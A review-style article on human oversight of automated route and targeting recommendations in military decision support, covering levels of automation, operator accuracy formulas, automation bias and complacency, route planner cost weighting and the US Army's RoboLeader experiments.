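# Human oversight of automated route and targeting recommendations in military decision support

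## What the operator supervises and how performance is measured

Human oversight of military decision support means judging what software recommends and deciding whether to accept it. In a typical case, a convoy approaches a possible hazard on the road, a program proposes a detour, and the operator has seconds to respond. *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) reports two experiments on this situation, conducted for the US Army Research Laboratory. One in three of the program's proposals was wrong. Volunteers had 15 seconds to acknowledge each message, after which the simulation paused until they accepted or rejected the new route.

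A decision support system is software that analyses information and proposes an action but leaves the decision to a person. That person, the operator, supervises the system and is accountable for accepting or rejecting its recommendations. Armed forces use these systems to route convoys and drones, to plan for groups of uncrewed air, ground or sea vehicles and, in recent wars, to propose targets for attack.

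Accepting or rejecting a recommendation is a small part of the operator's job. The operator first has to notice the alert, then check it against other evidence. In the convoy simulation, that evidence consisted of hazard icons on a map and messages from a commander, who confirmed some hazards and reported that others had cleared. Two of the commander's 12 updates in each mission gave the operator grounds to overrule the program, and the same text feed carried messages meant for other units. The operator then accepts, rejects or, in systems that allow it, edits the proposal, and watches the execution because a clear road may not stay clear. The operator also has other duties throughout. Wright's volunteers searched camera feeds for hostile figures among civilians and friendly soldiers, and received a new message about every 30 seconds. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan, in a report on networked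 warfare, list information overload among ten problems that could significantly affect people who supervise automated systems.

Barnes, Chen and Hill (2017) write in *Humans and Autonomy* that all combat systems remain under ultimate human control because battlefields are uncertain and human lives are at stake. They compare the relationship between the software and its supervisor to that between a soldier and a commander. They also concede that waiting for human agreement may be impractical when events move fast or when one person controls many vehicles, which leaves open how much the software may do without that agreement.

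### How much the machine does by itself

The usual measure of autonomy, meaning how much of a task the machine does by itself, is a ten-level scale by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000). The table follows the paraphrase by Wright and colleagues and illustrates the levels with one example, a convoy approaching a blocked road.

| Level | What the machine does | The convoy at the blocked road |
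|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | The operator finds a detour on the map and redirects the vehicles |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | The screen lists every passable detour |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | The screen lists three detours |
| 4 | Suggests one option | The screen shows one detour; the operator still has to redirect the vehicles |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the operator approves | The operator clicks "accept" and the convoy turns |
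| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | The convoy turns in 15 seconds unless the operator objects |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the operator | The convoy turns and a message reports the new route |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the operator only on request | The convoy turns; the operator learns why by asking |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the operator only if the software so decides | The convoy turns, with or without a message |
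| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the operator | The convoy turns and the operator has no say |

Most of the argument about oversight concerns Levels 5 and 6. At Level 5, management by consent, the machine acts only after the operator approves. At Level 6, management by exception, it acts unless the operator vetoes the action in time. Which level a system uses depends on what happens when the operator does nothing, not on whether the screen shows a countdown. In the convoy simulation, the vehicles stayed on their original road if the operator did not answer a message, so this was management by consent despite the 15-second limit. Missile defence can use management by exception. Barnes and colleagues describe an arrangement in which the defences engage automatically after a critical time limit unless the operator overrides the system first.

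Under management by exception, a distracted operator therefore accepts every recommendation in effect, whereas under management by consent the operator's inattention lets the convoy drive on towards the hazard. Which default is safer depends on which mistake is worse. If the operator clicks "accept" by habit, consent works much like exception.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens also divided the work into four stages of information processing, and a system can be automated to a different level in each. For the convoy, information acquisition means collecting hazard reports. Information analysis means working out which hazards lie on the route and whether the reports are still current. Decision selection means choosing the detour, and action implementation means steering the vehicles onto it. Barnes and colleagues consider filtering information a good candidate for automation, whereas choosing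 an action with grave consequences usually requires human oversight. But if software filters the reports, the operator's consent to the detour is a weaker check than it appears, because the operator relies on evidence the software selected, and one missing report can distort both the recommendation and the operator's judgement of it.

The scale describes who may act, but it is a poorer guide to how busy operators use their authority. In a reply to Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agree that models of this type may fail to describe how operators behave in complex systems. Measuring that behavior requires counting the recommendations operators accept and reject.

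### Four outcomes and a formula

A recommendation is right or wrong, and the operator accepts or rejects it, which gives four outcomes.

| | Operator accepts | Operator rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation is right | Correct acceptance | Incorrect rejection |
| Recommendation is wrong | Incorrect acceptance | Correct rejection |

Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, use the same four cases under slightly different names and add up the two good ones to get the accuracy of the final decisions. Their sum is easier to use when written with three quantities. Let r be the system's reliability, the share of its recommendations that are right. Let m be the share of right recommendations that the operator accepts, and c the share of wrong ones that the operator catches. Then:

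accuracy = r × m + (1 − r) × c

An operator can make a system's results slightly worse without seeming careless. For example, a system might be right 90% of the time, with an operator who accepts 95% of its correct recommendations and catches 40% of its errors. Out of 1,000 recommendations, the operator would accept 855 of the 900 correct ones and catch 40 of the 100 wrong ones. That makes 895 correct decisions, an accuracy of 89.5%, compared with 90% if the operator had accepted every recommendation.

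If the same operator uses a system with a reliability of 0.67, close to that of the convoy program, the formula gives 0.67 × 0.95 + 0.33 × 0.4, or about 0.77. This is well above the 0.67 the operator would get by accepting every recommendation.

An operator improves on the machine when the errors caught, (1 − r) × c, outnumber the correct recommendations rejected, r × (1 − m). With m at 0.95 and c at 0.4, this holds for any reliability below about 0.89. The condition becomes harder to meet as reliability rises. At a reliability of 0.99, even an operator who catches every error must reject no more than about 1% of correct recommendations to break even.

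The example holds m and c fixed while r changes, but they are unlikely to stay fixed with real people. Schoeffer and colleagues cite experiments by Dunning and others in which people relied too much on highly skilled automation and too little on less skilled automation. If that pattern carries over to military crews, c falls as systems improve and the remaining errors become fewer and harder to find.

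It also matters that researchers report m and c separately, as *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) recommends, because total accuracy can rise without any improvement in operators' judgement. If an operator cannot tell good advice from bad and accepts 70% of it, advice with a reliability of 0.9 gives an accuracy of 0.66. If the same operator accepts 90%, accuracy rises to 0.82. Schoeffer's *On the Interdependence of Reliance Behavior and Accuracy* describes this effect, in which people who accept advice regardless of whether it is correct raise their expected accuracy by accepting more of it. An interface that improves measured performance may therefore only have made operators accept advice more often.

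The rate at which operators agree with a system does not by itself show how accurate their decisions are. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of a system that is right two-thirds of the time and people who follow it two-thirds of the time. Their final accuracy could be 100% if they override only wrong advice, or 33.3% if they override only correct advice.

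The formula assumes that an operator who rejects wrong advice then takes the right action. That is fair for the convoy, where the only alternative to the detour was the original road, but it can fail badly when there are more than two options. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), participants answered questions on which an AI model had low confidence, and those who rejected a wrong suggestion gave the right answer only 28.9% of the time. These questions were hard and had nothing to do with convoys, but if the same rate applied in the example with a reliability of 0.67, accuracy would drop from about 0.77 to 0.675, which is hardly better than accepting everything. The formula also leaves out editing, because a route that the operator has altered fits none of the four outcomes.

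The formula also counts every error as equally bad. In the example with a reliability of 0.9, the operator prevented 40 incorrect acceptances per 1,000 recommendations but added 45 incorrect rejections. The operator was still a net benefit if accepting a wrong recommendation is more than about 1.13 times as bad as rejecting a right one. For a proposed strike, the ratio could be enormous, since an incorrect acceptance may kill civilians while an incorrect rejection may only delay an attack on a valid target. For an incoming missile, an incorrect rejection may be the error that kills people. Someone has to decide the ratio, because no experiment can determine it.

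### Why operators accept or reject wrongly

Automation bias means following a machine's advice more than its accuracy or the other evidence warrants. The obvious sign is a low c. Wright and colleagues planted two wrong suggestions in each of three missions and counted how many the operator accepted, from 0 to 6. But a high count does not prove that the advice caused the mistakes, because the operator might have chosen the same bad routes unaided. One remedy is to compare operators who receive advice with others who decide without it. Another is to ask for the operator's own answer first, then show the advice and allow a change of answer. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on AI advice and found this two-step method in 20 of them. It distinguishes people who abandoned a right answer from those who were wrong from the start. Schoeffer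 and colleagues object that people who have given a first answer may cling to it, and that many real decisions don't include an independent first answer. Few convoy commanders, for example, will plan their own detour before reading the system's recommendation.

Complacency is a failure of attention in which an operator checks an automated system less than its error rate warrants, whereas automation bias shows up in the decision. Parasuraman and Riley group the consequences of both under "misuse", an overreliance on automation that can lead to failures of monitoring or to biased decisions. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues separate the two in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* by varying the type of machine error, using incorrect advice to test for automation bias and missing advice to test for complacency. If the convoy program gives no warning of an ambush shown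 on the map, an operator who drives into it has failed to monitor, because there was no bad recommendation to follow.

Wright and colleagues used incorrect acceptances as their measure of complacent behaviour. They also recorded decision times, because a quick answer may mean that the operator deliberated little. It may also mean that the decision was easy, so decision time alone is a weak sign of complacency. A more direct measure is whether the operator opened or looked at the evidence before deciding.

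These experiments give operators other duties because, according to the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention. A laboratory task in which operators only judge recommendations would probably understate complacency. A short task would probably understate it too, if the FAA, the US civil aviation regulator, is right that people cannot sustain awareness of a system's state by passively watching it.

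Algorithm aversion is the opposite error, in which the operator rejects a machine's advice even though it is accurate enough to follow. A low m is the sign of it here. The convoy experiments offered 12 correct suggestions over three missions, and Wright's team interpreted each incorrect rejection as a sign of low trust, poor situation awareness, or both. These causes call for different remedies, but the count doesn't distinguish between them. Giving another group the same advice and attributing it to a human adviser would help, since people who dislike algorithms should then accept more of it.

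Many studies also ask operators how much they trust the system, but the answers are a poor substitute for m and c. Trust is an attitude towards the system as a whole. An operator short of time may follow advice they distrust, and one who trusts the system highly may still overrule it in a particular case. Raees and Papangelis conclude that trust ratings do not show whether people rely on advice appropriately. In 20 of the 22 experiments they reviewed, the participants were lay people or paid online workers, whose values of m and c may differ a good deal from those of trained crews.

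### Situation awareness and workload

Situation awareness is the operator's grasp of what is present, what it means and what will happen next. Mica Endsley defined these as three levels, each building on the one before. Researchers measure them by asking the operator questions during the task. In the convoy simulation, the questions took the form of requests from command, with 18 per mission, six for each level. An operator might have to report what was on the street, explain a route choice or predict whether the convoy would run into trouble further on.

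The levels of situation awareness are worth scoring separately because an operator can do well on one and poorly on another. Endsley and Kiris (1995), whose experiment Wright and colleagues summarise, found that an intermediate level of automation helped operators perceive their situation but did not improve their comprehension of it. Such an operator can identify every icon on the map and still not realise that a detour serves no useful purpose.

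Workload is the mental effort a task demands. The standard measure is the NASA-TLX, a post-task questionnaire in which people rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance. In the full version, they also pick which factor mattered more in each pair of the six, and these choices set the weights in the total score.

Because the questionnaire depends on memory and honesty, Wright's team added eye tracking. Pupils widen under mental load, but they also react to light and viewing angle. Long fixations, when the eye rests on one point, usually accompany deeper thought, although studies of prolonged watching have also linked them to daydreaming. Workload scores are similarly hard to interpret, because an operator who checks every recommendation against the map will probably report a high workload, and a low score may come from someone who has stopped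 checking.

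## How an automated planner ranks routes, and what the operator can check

Most route planners divide the map into a network of points joined by short segments, give each segment a penalty score, search for the path with the lowest total, and draw it on the screen. To judge whether the route is good, an operator has to ask where the scores came from.

*ARGUS* (Soares and Grilo, 2025) describes a planner of this kind for uncrewed ground vehicles. It lays a grid of square cells over the terrain, each perhaps 25 metres across, and links neighbouring cells unless an obstacle lies between them. The travel time for a link is its length divided by the speed the vehicle can manage on that surface and slope. A 25-metre link takes five seconds at 5 metres per second and 25 seconds at 1 metre per second. *Winter route planning algorithm* (DVIDS) describes a US Army planner, now in early testing, that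 also accounts for snowpack and vehicle type.

Danger is harder to quantify. ARGUS calculates it for each cell by multiplying the probability that the enemy detects the vehicle there by the consequences of detection. The probability is 1 close to an enemy sensor and falls to zero at the edge of the sensor's range. Because the sensor's position is usually uncertain, intelligence staff supply a probability for each cell it might occupy, and the software averages over those positions. If two sensors might independently detect the vehicle in the same cell, with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.5, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.7 × 0.5, or 0.65.

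The search is the most dependable part of the planner. Dijkstra's algorithm spreads outwards from the vehicle's position, always extending the lowest-cost path found so far, until it reaches the destination. A* (pronounced "A star") ranks each path by its cost so far plus an estimate of the remaining cost, so it explores the more promising directions first. Both find the lowest-cost path, provided that the A* estimate never exceeds the true remaining cost. In a maze benchmark that Soares and Grilo cite, both found the same 38-step path, but Dijkstra's algorithm examined 738 points and A* examined 323. If either returns a bad route, the fault is almost certainly in the map, the costs or the weights.

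### Trading minutes against exposure

Travel time and danger have no common unit, so the planner needs a weight to compare them. Planners commonly minimise time plus this weight multiplied by exposure, the danger accumulated along the route. *UGV-Conditioned Multi-UAV Informative Planning on a Shared Exposure Belief* (Oerlemans, Shi and Popović, 2026) uses this formula for a ground vehicle whose drones look for threats ahead of it.

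Suppose route A takes 20 minutes with an exposure of 6, and route B takes 30 minutes with an exposure of 2. If time has a weight of 1, the ranking depends only on the exposure weight.

| Exposure weight | Cost of route A | Cost of route B | Route on the screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26 | 32 | A |
| 2 | 32 | 34 | A |
| 2.5 | 35 | 35 | Tie |
| 3 | 38 | 36 | B |
| 5 | 50 | 40 | B |

Route B takes ten minutes longer than the alternative but has four fewer units of exposure, so it ranks higher whenever avoiding one unit of exposure is worth more than 2.5 minutes. Whether it is depends on how urgent the mission is and how much risk the commander will accept, neither of which is on the map.

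This makes operators harder to score. An operator who rejects route A may have read the map correctly but given exposure more weight than the planner did. Perelman, Wright and colleagues (2020), in *Human-Autonomy Teaming Essential Research Program Project 2*, cite an earlier experiment in which people and programs planning routes together generally converged on two to six types of solution, each of which might be reasonable under some set of priorities. A recommendation is therefore right or wrong only relative to a set of weights, and an experimenter who counts incorrect rejections has to fix those weights in advance and tell the participants what they are.

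A weighted sum can also miss a sensible compromise. Suppose route C takes 26 minutes with an exposure of 4.5. It is safer than A and faster than B, but it beats A only if the weight is above 4 and beats B only if the weight is below 1.6, so no weight ranks it first. A commander with 27 minutes available would still want it, and a planner that minimises exposure within a time limit would find it. Soares and Grilo built a search algorithm for this time-limited problem, which is much harder to compute than minimising a weighted sum. *APULSE* (2025) explains how the algorithm stores travel time and risk as separate values.

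### What a single drawn line hides

The operator has three main things to check: missing threats, stale data and wrong weights. Each can reverse the ranking in the example.

With an exposure weight of 2, the planner scores route A at 32 and route B at 34, and ranks A first because lower scores are better. If the map lacks an enemy position that would raise A's exposure from 6 to 8, A's score should be 36 and B should rank first. An operator who has a scout's report of that position can spot the omission only if the screen shows which threats the planner used.

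Stale data can cause the opposite mistake. With a weight of 3, the planner ranks B ahead of A, 36 to 38. If one of the threats on A has since left and A's exposure is now 5, A's total falls to 35, and the detour wastes ten minutes. To catch this, the operator needs to know how old each report is. The commander's messages in the convoy simulation, some of which reported that a hazard had cleared, required this type of check.

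Weights are the hardest of the three to check from a map because the map doesn't show them. Route A looks the same whether the weight is 0.5, where it ranks first by a wide margin, or 2.4, where it barely ranks first. Showing the operator the weight at which the ranking flips would help.

The line also doesn't show whether the planner is avoiding a known danger or an area it knows little about. The planner by Oerlemans and colleagues scores each cell by its expected exposure plus a penalty for uncertainty, set at half a standard deviation. The vehicle may therefore avoid a valley because the enemy is there or because no drone has looked. In the second case, the operator might do better to send a drone than accept the detour, but the detour looks the same in both cases. In simulations without human operators, the full method reduced the vehicle's cumulative exposure by 38% compared with replanning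 on terrain data.

An approved route may also be replaced or changed, because this planner calculates a new one whenever a drone finds a threat, and ARGUS repairs its routes as information arrives. Under management by consent, somebody has to decide how far a route can change before it needs new approval.

One remedy is to show several routes with separate figures for each. In a fictional scenario in *Meaningful Human Command* (2026), a ground vehicle offers its commander a fast route, a partly covered one and a highly concealed one, with estimates of time, detection risk, energy use and mechanical failure. The operational planning software in *IFPV* (2026) calculates the expected success, losses and time for each candidate route. Commanders can apply their own weights to such figures, but the recent engineering work gives little evidence on whether they would choose better routes. Soares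 and Grilo's exercise with the Portuguese Army showed that vehicle control systems could use the routes, but it did not show that a commander would notice a bad one. *Autonomous generation of different courses of action in mechanized combat operations* (2025) lists the interaction between the system and the decision-maker as an open question.

*PATH* (2026), a study of remote off-road driving, reports a mean NASA-TLX workload score of 22.2 with route and speed recommendations and 34.7 without them. But participants rated the condition without recommendations first, and they were rating the workload they expected.

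### The Transparent Route Planner and Comparator Display

Perelman and colleagues report that the US Army Research Laboratory has tested two displays that address parts of this problem. Both were added to the Warfighter Machine Interface, the screen from which a crew would command robotic combat vehicles. The original screen only connected the vehicle's position to its destination, so the crew could not tell whether the vehicle would go through a city or around it. The Transparent Route Planner, one of the two displays, draws the whole path in advance.

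The simulated map was a grid of 967 by 967 cells, each three metres square. It had separate cost layers for obstacles, 10 electromagnetic threats such as jammers, and 15 physical threats such as possible roadside bombs. An open cell had a cost of 1 and an obstacle had an infinite cost. The software spread the cost of each threat over the surrounding cells, added up the layers the crew member had selected and ran a hierarchical version of the A* search algorithm. The scale of the costs in each layer determines its weight in the total, so doubling every cost in the electromagnetic layer would double that layer's weight. The researchers recommend that future versions show the weights and let the operator change them.

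The Comparator Display is a chart with a column for each criterion, such as fuel use, signal quality and avoidance of possible bombs. Each route appears as a coloured symbol in every column, and a higher symbol means a better result. A final column gives an overall score. The planner may have used one criterion to find a route, but the chart shows how it scores on all of them, so a crew member can see how much less safe a fuel-saving route is.

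The revised chart scales each value against the best route in its column. This makes proportions easy to see but removes the absolute amounts. Exposures of 6 and 2 would look the same as exposures of 0.06 and 0.02, although the second pair might not justify any detour.

Ten civilian employees of the laboratory took part in the tests. In the first, they completed 25 trials, alternating between the original screen and the Transparent Route Planner. In each trial they drew the route they thought the vehicle would take, and the researchers measured the area between the drawn route and the real one. The average error fell 83%, from 6,866 cells with the original screen to 1,195 with the new planner, or from about 6.2 to 1.1 hectares. The Army's report gives the improvement as 319%, which does not follow from these averages. The reduction is less impressive than it sounds, because the new planner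 displayed the correct route and participants only had to copy it. The researchers say the remaining error came from the drawing task.

The test of the Comparator Display was more demanding. Participants saw a map with threats and a single route, and had to work out whether the planner had considered obstacles alone, electromagnetic threats, physical threats or all of them. They did 44 trials without the display's chart and then the same 44 with it. Nine of the ten did better with the chart, and the average improvement was 15.89%, short of the programme's 25% goal for crews' understanding. Some of the gain may have come from practice, since the trials with the chart always came second.

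The participants used an earlier version of the chart, which compared one route at a time with the shortest path, so the tests did not cover the chart's main purpose, comparing several routes side by side. Participants found the scale hard to understand, so the researchers changed it. Participants were also not asked to accept or reject a route, and the tests do not estimate how many wrong routes an operator would catch.

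### When the computer proposes a route first

Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) did measure this in a civil experiment, reported in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*. They asked 30 airline pilots, who averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying experience, to reroute an aircraft in flight because of bad weather. Each group of ten pilots used a different version of a planning tool, and all 30 worked through the same four cases in the same order.

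In the third case, a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio met scattered thunderstorms, some too high to fly over. When asked for a route with no turbulence and no rain, the program proposed an eastern detour between two severe storms. A western detour was the better choice, because summer storms in Texas are notoriously volatile and these two could have merged, but the program had treated the weather forecast as certain.

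| Version of the tool | Who proposed the route | Pilots who chose the poor eastern route |
|---|---|---|
| Sketching only | The pilot drew it; the computer calculated fuel and time | 1 of 10 |
| Route on request | The pilot drew it or asked the computer for one within set limits on turbulence and rain | 3 of 10 |
| Automatic proposal | The computer showed its route at the start; the pilot could still draw or request others | 4 of 10 |

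The sketching group shows what pilots do without advice, and one of its ten pilots came up with the poor route. The difference between that and four out of ten in the other group could easily be due to chance, since Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small samples, gives a p-value of about 0.30.

The first case provides firmer evidence that the tool changed how pilots planned. All 30 flew north around a line of storms, and 18 of the 20 who could get a route from the computer took the one it suggested. Of the ten who sketched their own routes, two chose that one and six stayed further from the storm. The difference was statistically significant, though every route chosen in this case was acceptable.

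Layton and colleagues explain this by what each version made the pilots look at. The sketchers built the route one leg at a time. North of the storm, they had to zoom in and decide whether to fly on or turn towards the destination, and at that scale they could see that turning early would take them close to the forecast storm. Some then wondered what would happen if the storm moved further north. Pilots who received a finished route mostly viewed it on the national map, thought it looked fine and never faced that decision. Six sketchers worked out more than one route in detail, compared with one pilot in each of the other groups.

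In the San Antonio case, the early proposal still narrowed the search, although nine of the ten pilots with the automatic version explored more than one general direction in detail, compared with five sketchers and three of those who could request a route. Several pilots with the automatic version worked out the western route, rejected it because of moderate turbulence near its end and returned to the eastern one. That comparison favoured the eastern route from the start, because the program had selected it for having no forecast turbulence. The eastern route's main weakness was that the forecast might be wrong, and these pilots showed no sign of considering that. One of them said afterwards that he would have preferred to go west.

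Removing the computer's suggestions would have created other problems. In the second case, four sketchers went south into headwinds, which used about 3% more fuel and took eight minutes longer. In the third, one sketcher flew all the way around the storms and used 24% more fuel than the western route required. Layton and colleagues suggest that the computer should instead offer the best route on each side of a storm, so that the pilot has to look at the weather to choose between them. They warn that pilots might then fixate on the routes offered and miss a better one.

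*Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems* (Smith, McCoy and Layton, 1997) reports results from 27 airline dispatchers and 30 pilots. It concludes that an early recommendation affects how people assess the situation as well as how they evaluate the alternatives. A detour shown on a convoy commander's screen could therefore influence which hazard reports seem worth reading. The evidence for this is indirect, since the flight planners had no enemy and no 15-second limit.

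## RoboLeader: a robot team and increasing autonomy in route planning

RoboLeader is a software agent that replans routes for a team of robots and reports to one operator. The US Army Research Laboratory developed it with the University of Central Florida. A later version proposed the detours in the 2017 convoy experiments. Four earlier experiments, published between 2010 and 2013, tested what operators gain when such an agent takes over more of the planning.

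The Army wanted one soldier to supervise several robots. In *RoboLeader*, Chen, Barnes and colleagues (2010) cite a review in which Wang and others found that the benefit of adding robots levels off somewhere between four and nine or more, depending on how autonomous the robots are and how demanding their surroundings are. Wang's team also thought that automating navigation would help more than automating target recognition. In line with this, RoboLeader plans the routes, and the operator searches the robots' video for targets.

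### How RoboLeader replans a route

Three kinds of event trigger a new route. If an area turns out to be blocked or hostile, RoboLeader finds which robots are due to pass through it and draws a detour close around its edge. The detour rejoins the old route as soon as possible because the robots are on reconnaissance and any street they skip goes unsearched. If an area becomes urgent, RoboLeader calculates one path to it and a second from there to the original destination. If a robot breaks down, RoboLeader plots a path for the recovery team from the robot's position to its destination. The operator can approve or change the detour before the robot takes it.

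Chen and colleagues describe the path calculation as based on A*, but it is simpler than the A* search explained earlier. At each street corner, the program compares the neighbouring corners, moves to the one with the shortest straight-line distance to the destination, and repeats. It ignores the distance already covered, so it can choose a street that seems to lead towards the destination but results in a long detour. An operator with a map could sometimes find a shorter route.

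### Four robots or eight

The 2010 experiment randomly assigned 30 people from the Orlando area to work with RoboLeader or to plan every route by hand. Each participant completed one mission with four robots and one with eight, and each mission contained ten armed insurgents and ten roadside bombs. Six times per mission, an obstacle or an intelligence report made a robot's route unusable. Participants without RoboLeader had to notice the problem and redraw the route, while RoboLeader gave the others a new plan to accept or modify.

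| Average result | By hand, 4 robots | RoboLeader, 4 robots | By hand, 8 robots | RoboLeader, 8 robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurgents found, of 10 | 6.7 | 7.0 | 5.0 | 5.5 |
| Bombs found, of 10 | 8.3 | 8.4 | 7.3 | 7.0 |
| Situation awareness score | 2.3 | 2.4 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Workload (NASA-TLX) | 67.4 | 61.3 | 71.4 | 67.1 |

RoboLeader's only clear benefit was shorter missions, which took 20.7 minutes on average with it and 23.8 without it, or 13% less time. Detection, situation awareness and workload did not differ statistically significantly between the two groups. Doubling the number of robots made all three worse, and RoboLeader did not prevent this.

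Some of the time saved may have come from how RoboLeader used robots that finished early, rather than from detours. It proposed new routes that sent these robots to unsearched areas, whereas participants planning by hand had to think of that themselves.

### False alarms and missed warnings

*Effects Of Unreliable Automation And Individual Differences On Supervisory Control* (Chen, Barnes and Kenny, 2011) reports the next experiment, in which participants managed four ground robots with a RoboLeader designed to be right only 60% or 90% of the time. It was prone either to false alarms, giving warnings when nothing was wrong, or to misses, failing to warn when a robot needed a new route. The participants also had to answer communications and watch gauges, and in some conditions friendly soldiers cluttered the scene.

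The type of error affected target detection, route editing and situation awareness. In *RoboLeader*, a progress report on the project, Chen, Barnes and Qu (2011) add that misses did more harm than false alarms when participants had to find a safe route.

This makes sense because a false alarm is a message about a particular robot and street, so the operator knows what to check, while a miss gives no such cue. The operator can catch a miss only by watching every route all the time, which is the work RoboLeader was supposed to take over. The two versions could therefore be equally reliable and still need quite different supervision.

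The accuracy formula in the first section also leaves out misses, because it counts only the recommendations a system makes. An operator could accept every correct detour, reject every wrong one and still lose a robot to a hazard that RoboLeader did not flag.

### Trapping a moving truck

The progress report describes a third experiment, in which 28 participants used four ground robots to corner a truck moving at about 3 miles per hour. A drone tracked the truck and showed its position on the map. The participants also watched the robots' video for insurgents. Each participant worked at four settings, in varied order.

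| Setting | The operator's part in planning | Participants who trapped the truck |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Set every waypoint for each robot | 63% |
| Semi-autonomous | Chose where each robot should end up; RoboLeader found the way | 96% |
| Semi-autonomous with display | The same, with bar charts showing how well the robots were closing in | 86% |
| Fully automated | Accepted, changed or rejected RoboLeader's end points and routes | 86% |

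The setting called "fully automated" was management by consent. RoboLeader identified the street corners the truck could escape through, calculated a path from every robot to every corner, and assigned the robot with the shortest path first, then the next closest.

Assigning robots in this order can produce a poor plan. Suppose robot A is one minute from the north exit and two from the south exit, while robot B is two minutes from the north exit and ten from the south. The rule sends A north and B south, so the trap closes after ten minutes, when swapping them would close it in two. Operators who noticed this could fix it, but the experiment did not measure how often they did so or whether their changes helped.

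Chen and colleagues conclude that full automation worked best, because its average entrapment score was significantly higher than that of any other setting. RoboLeader itself calculated that score from the number of escape routes with a robot assigned to them, so an agent that assigns robots to escape routes will naturally score well. Participants did at least as well at actually trapping the truck when they chose the end points themselves (96% against 86%), although that gap is only about three people.

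Participants were clearly worst at trapping the truck in the manual setting, and they rated its workload at 63.9, compared with 58.4 for the other three settings combined. They found between 61% and 64% of the insurgents in every setting, and their situation awareness did not differ between settings either. The researchers point out that the truck was slow, which made the chase easy and may have hidden some of RoboLeader's value.

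### More autonomy in a convoy

Wright, Chen and colleagues (2013), in *The Effects of Level of Autonomy on Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-Robot Control*, moved RoboLeader to a convoy of a drone, a ground robot and the operator's own crewed vehicle. Thirty participants each completed three missions, one at each level of autonomy. In the manual condition, they kept the vehicles properly spaced by pausing and restarting them, and changed the route when a hazard appeared. In the semi-autonomous condition, RoboLeader managed the spacing but did not help with routes. In the fully autonomous condition, it managed the spacing and also proposed detours, which it carried out if the operator approved. In all three conditions, the operator also searched the camera feeds for armed civilians and vehicles.

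| Average result | Manual | Spacing automated | Spacing automated and detours proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets found | 54.6% | 65.3% | 63.5% |
| False reports of a target | 2.4 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| Situation awareness questions answered correctly | 70.7% | 76.0% | 76.7% |
| Workload (NASA-TLX) | 69.1 | 55.2 | 47.5 |
| Viewing time spent on the cameras used to find targets | 59% | 77% | 77% |

The last row adds up the eye-tracking figures that Wright and colleagues give for each ground-level camera view.

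Automation helped participants find more targets, but the whole gain came from automatically keeping the vehicles apart. Proposing detours lowered reported workload by a further eight points but did not improve target detection. Comparing only the manual and fully autonomous conditions would therefore have wrongly credited RoboLeader's route planning with the gain in detection.

Wright and colleagues conclude that RoboLeader also improved situation awareness, but their figures don't support this for the group as a whole. Each mission had five questions, so the rise from 70.7% to 76.7% was less than a third of a question, and it was not statistically significant (p = 0.43).

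Participants generally found RoboLeader easy to use and said they trusted it, with an average score of about 125 on a survey that runs from 22 to 154. These scores did not correlate with how many targets participants found.

### Who benefited

Participants differed in ways the averages do not show. Before the missions, they took the Spatial Orientation Test, which measures how quickly and accurately someone can imagine facing another direction. The researchers split participants at the median score into two groups of 15.

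In the manual condition, the high-ability group answered 84% of the situation awareness questions correctly and the low-ability group 57%. With RoboLeader, the low-ability group scored almost as well as the high-ability group, which showed no apparent benefit. The low-ability group also found more targets with each increase in autonomy. The high-ability group detected targets best when only the spacing was automated, but fell back to about the low-ability group's level when RoboLeader also proposed detours. Wright and colleagues suggest that too much automation may harm skilled operators, and that a system should adapt to its user's skill.

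This is weak evidence for designing a system. Both interactions were statistically significant (p = 0.030 for detection and 0.028 for situation awareness), but the researchers also examined a second spatial test, attentional control and gaming experience. With that many comparisons, one or two results at this level could arise by chance. Scores on the second spatial test, in which participants judge whether two drawings could show the same cube after rotation, showed no such pattern for either measure.

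The earlier experiments also did not suggest that high-ability operators benefit less from the agent. In 2010, people with high spatial ability found more insurgents and more bombs whether or not they had RoboLeader. They found slightly more bombs with its help, but that difference was not significant. There is better evidence that spatial ability helps people search video. It is still unclear whether spatial ability also determines how much autonomy an operator should have.

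### Why less effort did not mean more targets found

RoboLeader took over part of the operator's work in every experiment, but this improved detection only in the convoy experiment, and only when RoboLeader handled the spacing between vehicles. The eye-tracking data suggest why. When participants kept the vehicles apart by hand, they spent 37% of their viewing time on the map. Automating the spacing cut this to 19%, and they spent most of the freed time on the cameras. When RoboLeader also proposed detours, planning felt easier, but time on the map barely changed, at 18%, so participants gained little extra time to search. Planning a detour by hand takes a few clicks several times in a mission, and the operator still has to look at the map to judge a proposed one.

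In the 2010 study, operators were told to finish the reconnaissance as quickly as possible. Those with RoboLeader found the same number of targets as those without it and finished three minutes sooner. A commander who wanted operators to find more targets would have to tell them to use the extra time for searching.

Chen and colleagues proposed complacency as another explanation. Participants had to click on a small video image to enlarge it before they could identify a target, and those with RoboLeader clicked significantly less often, which the researchers called complacent behaviour. But RoboLeader did not look for targets, so these clicks did not check its work, and the drop in clicks does not show that operators trusted its routes too much. Some of the drop must also be due to shorter missions. The number of clicks did not correlate significantly with the number of targets found.

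Complacency about routes should instead improve target detection, because an operator who approves detours without checking them has more time to watch the cameras, at least until he or she approves a bad one. The 2010 and 2013 experiments did not report incorrect acceptances, so neither can show whether RoboLeader made its operators complacent in the sense that matters for oversight.

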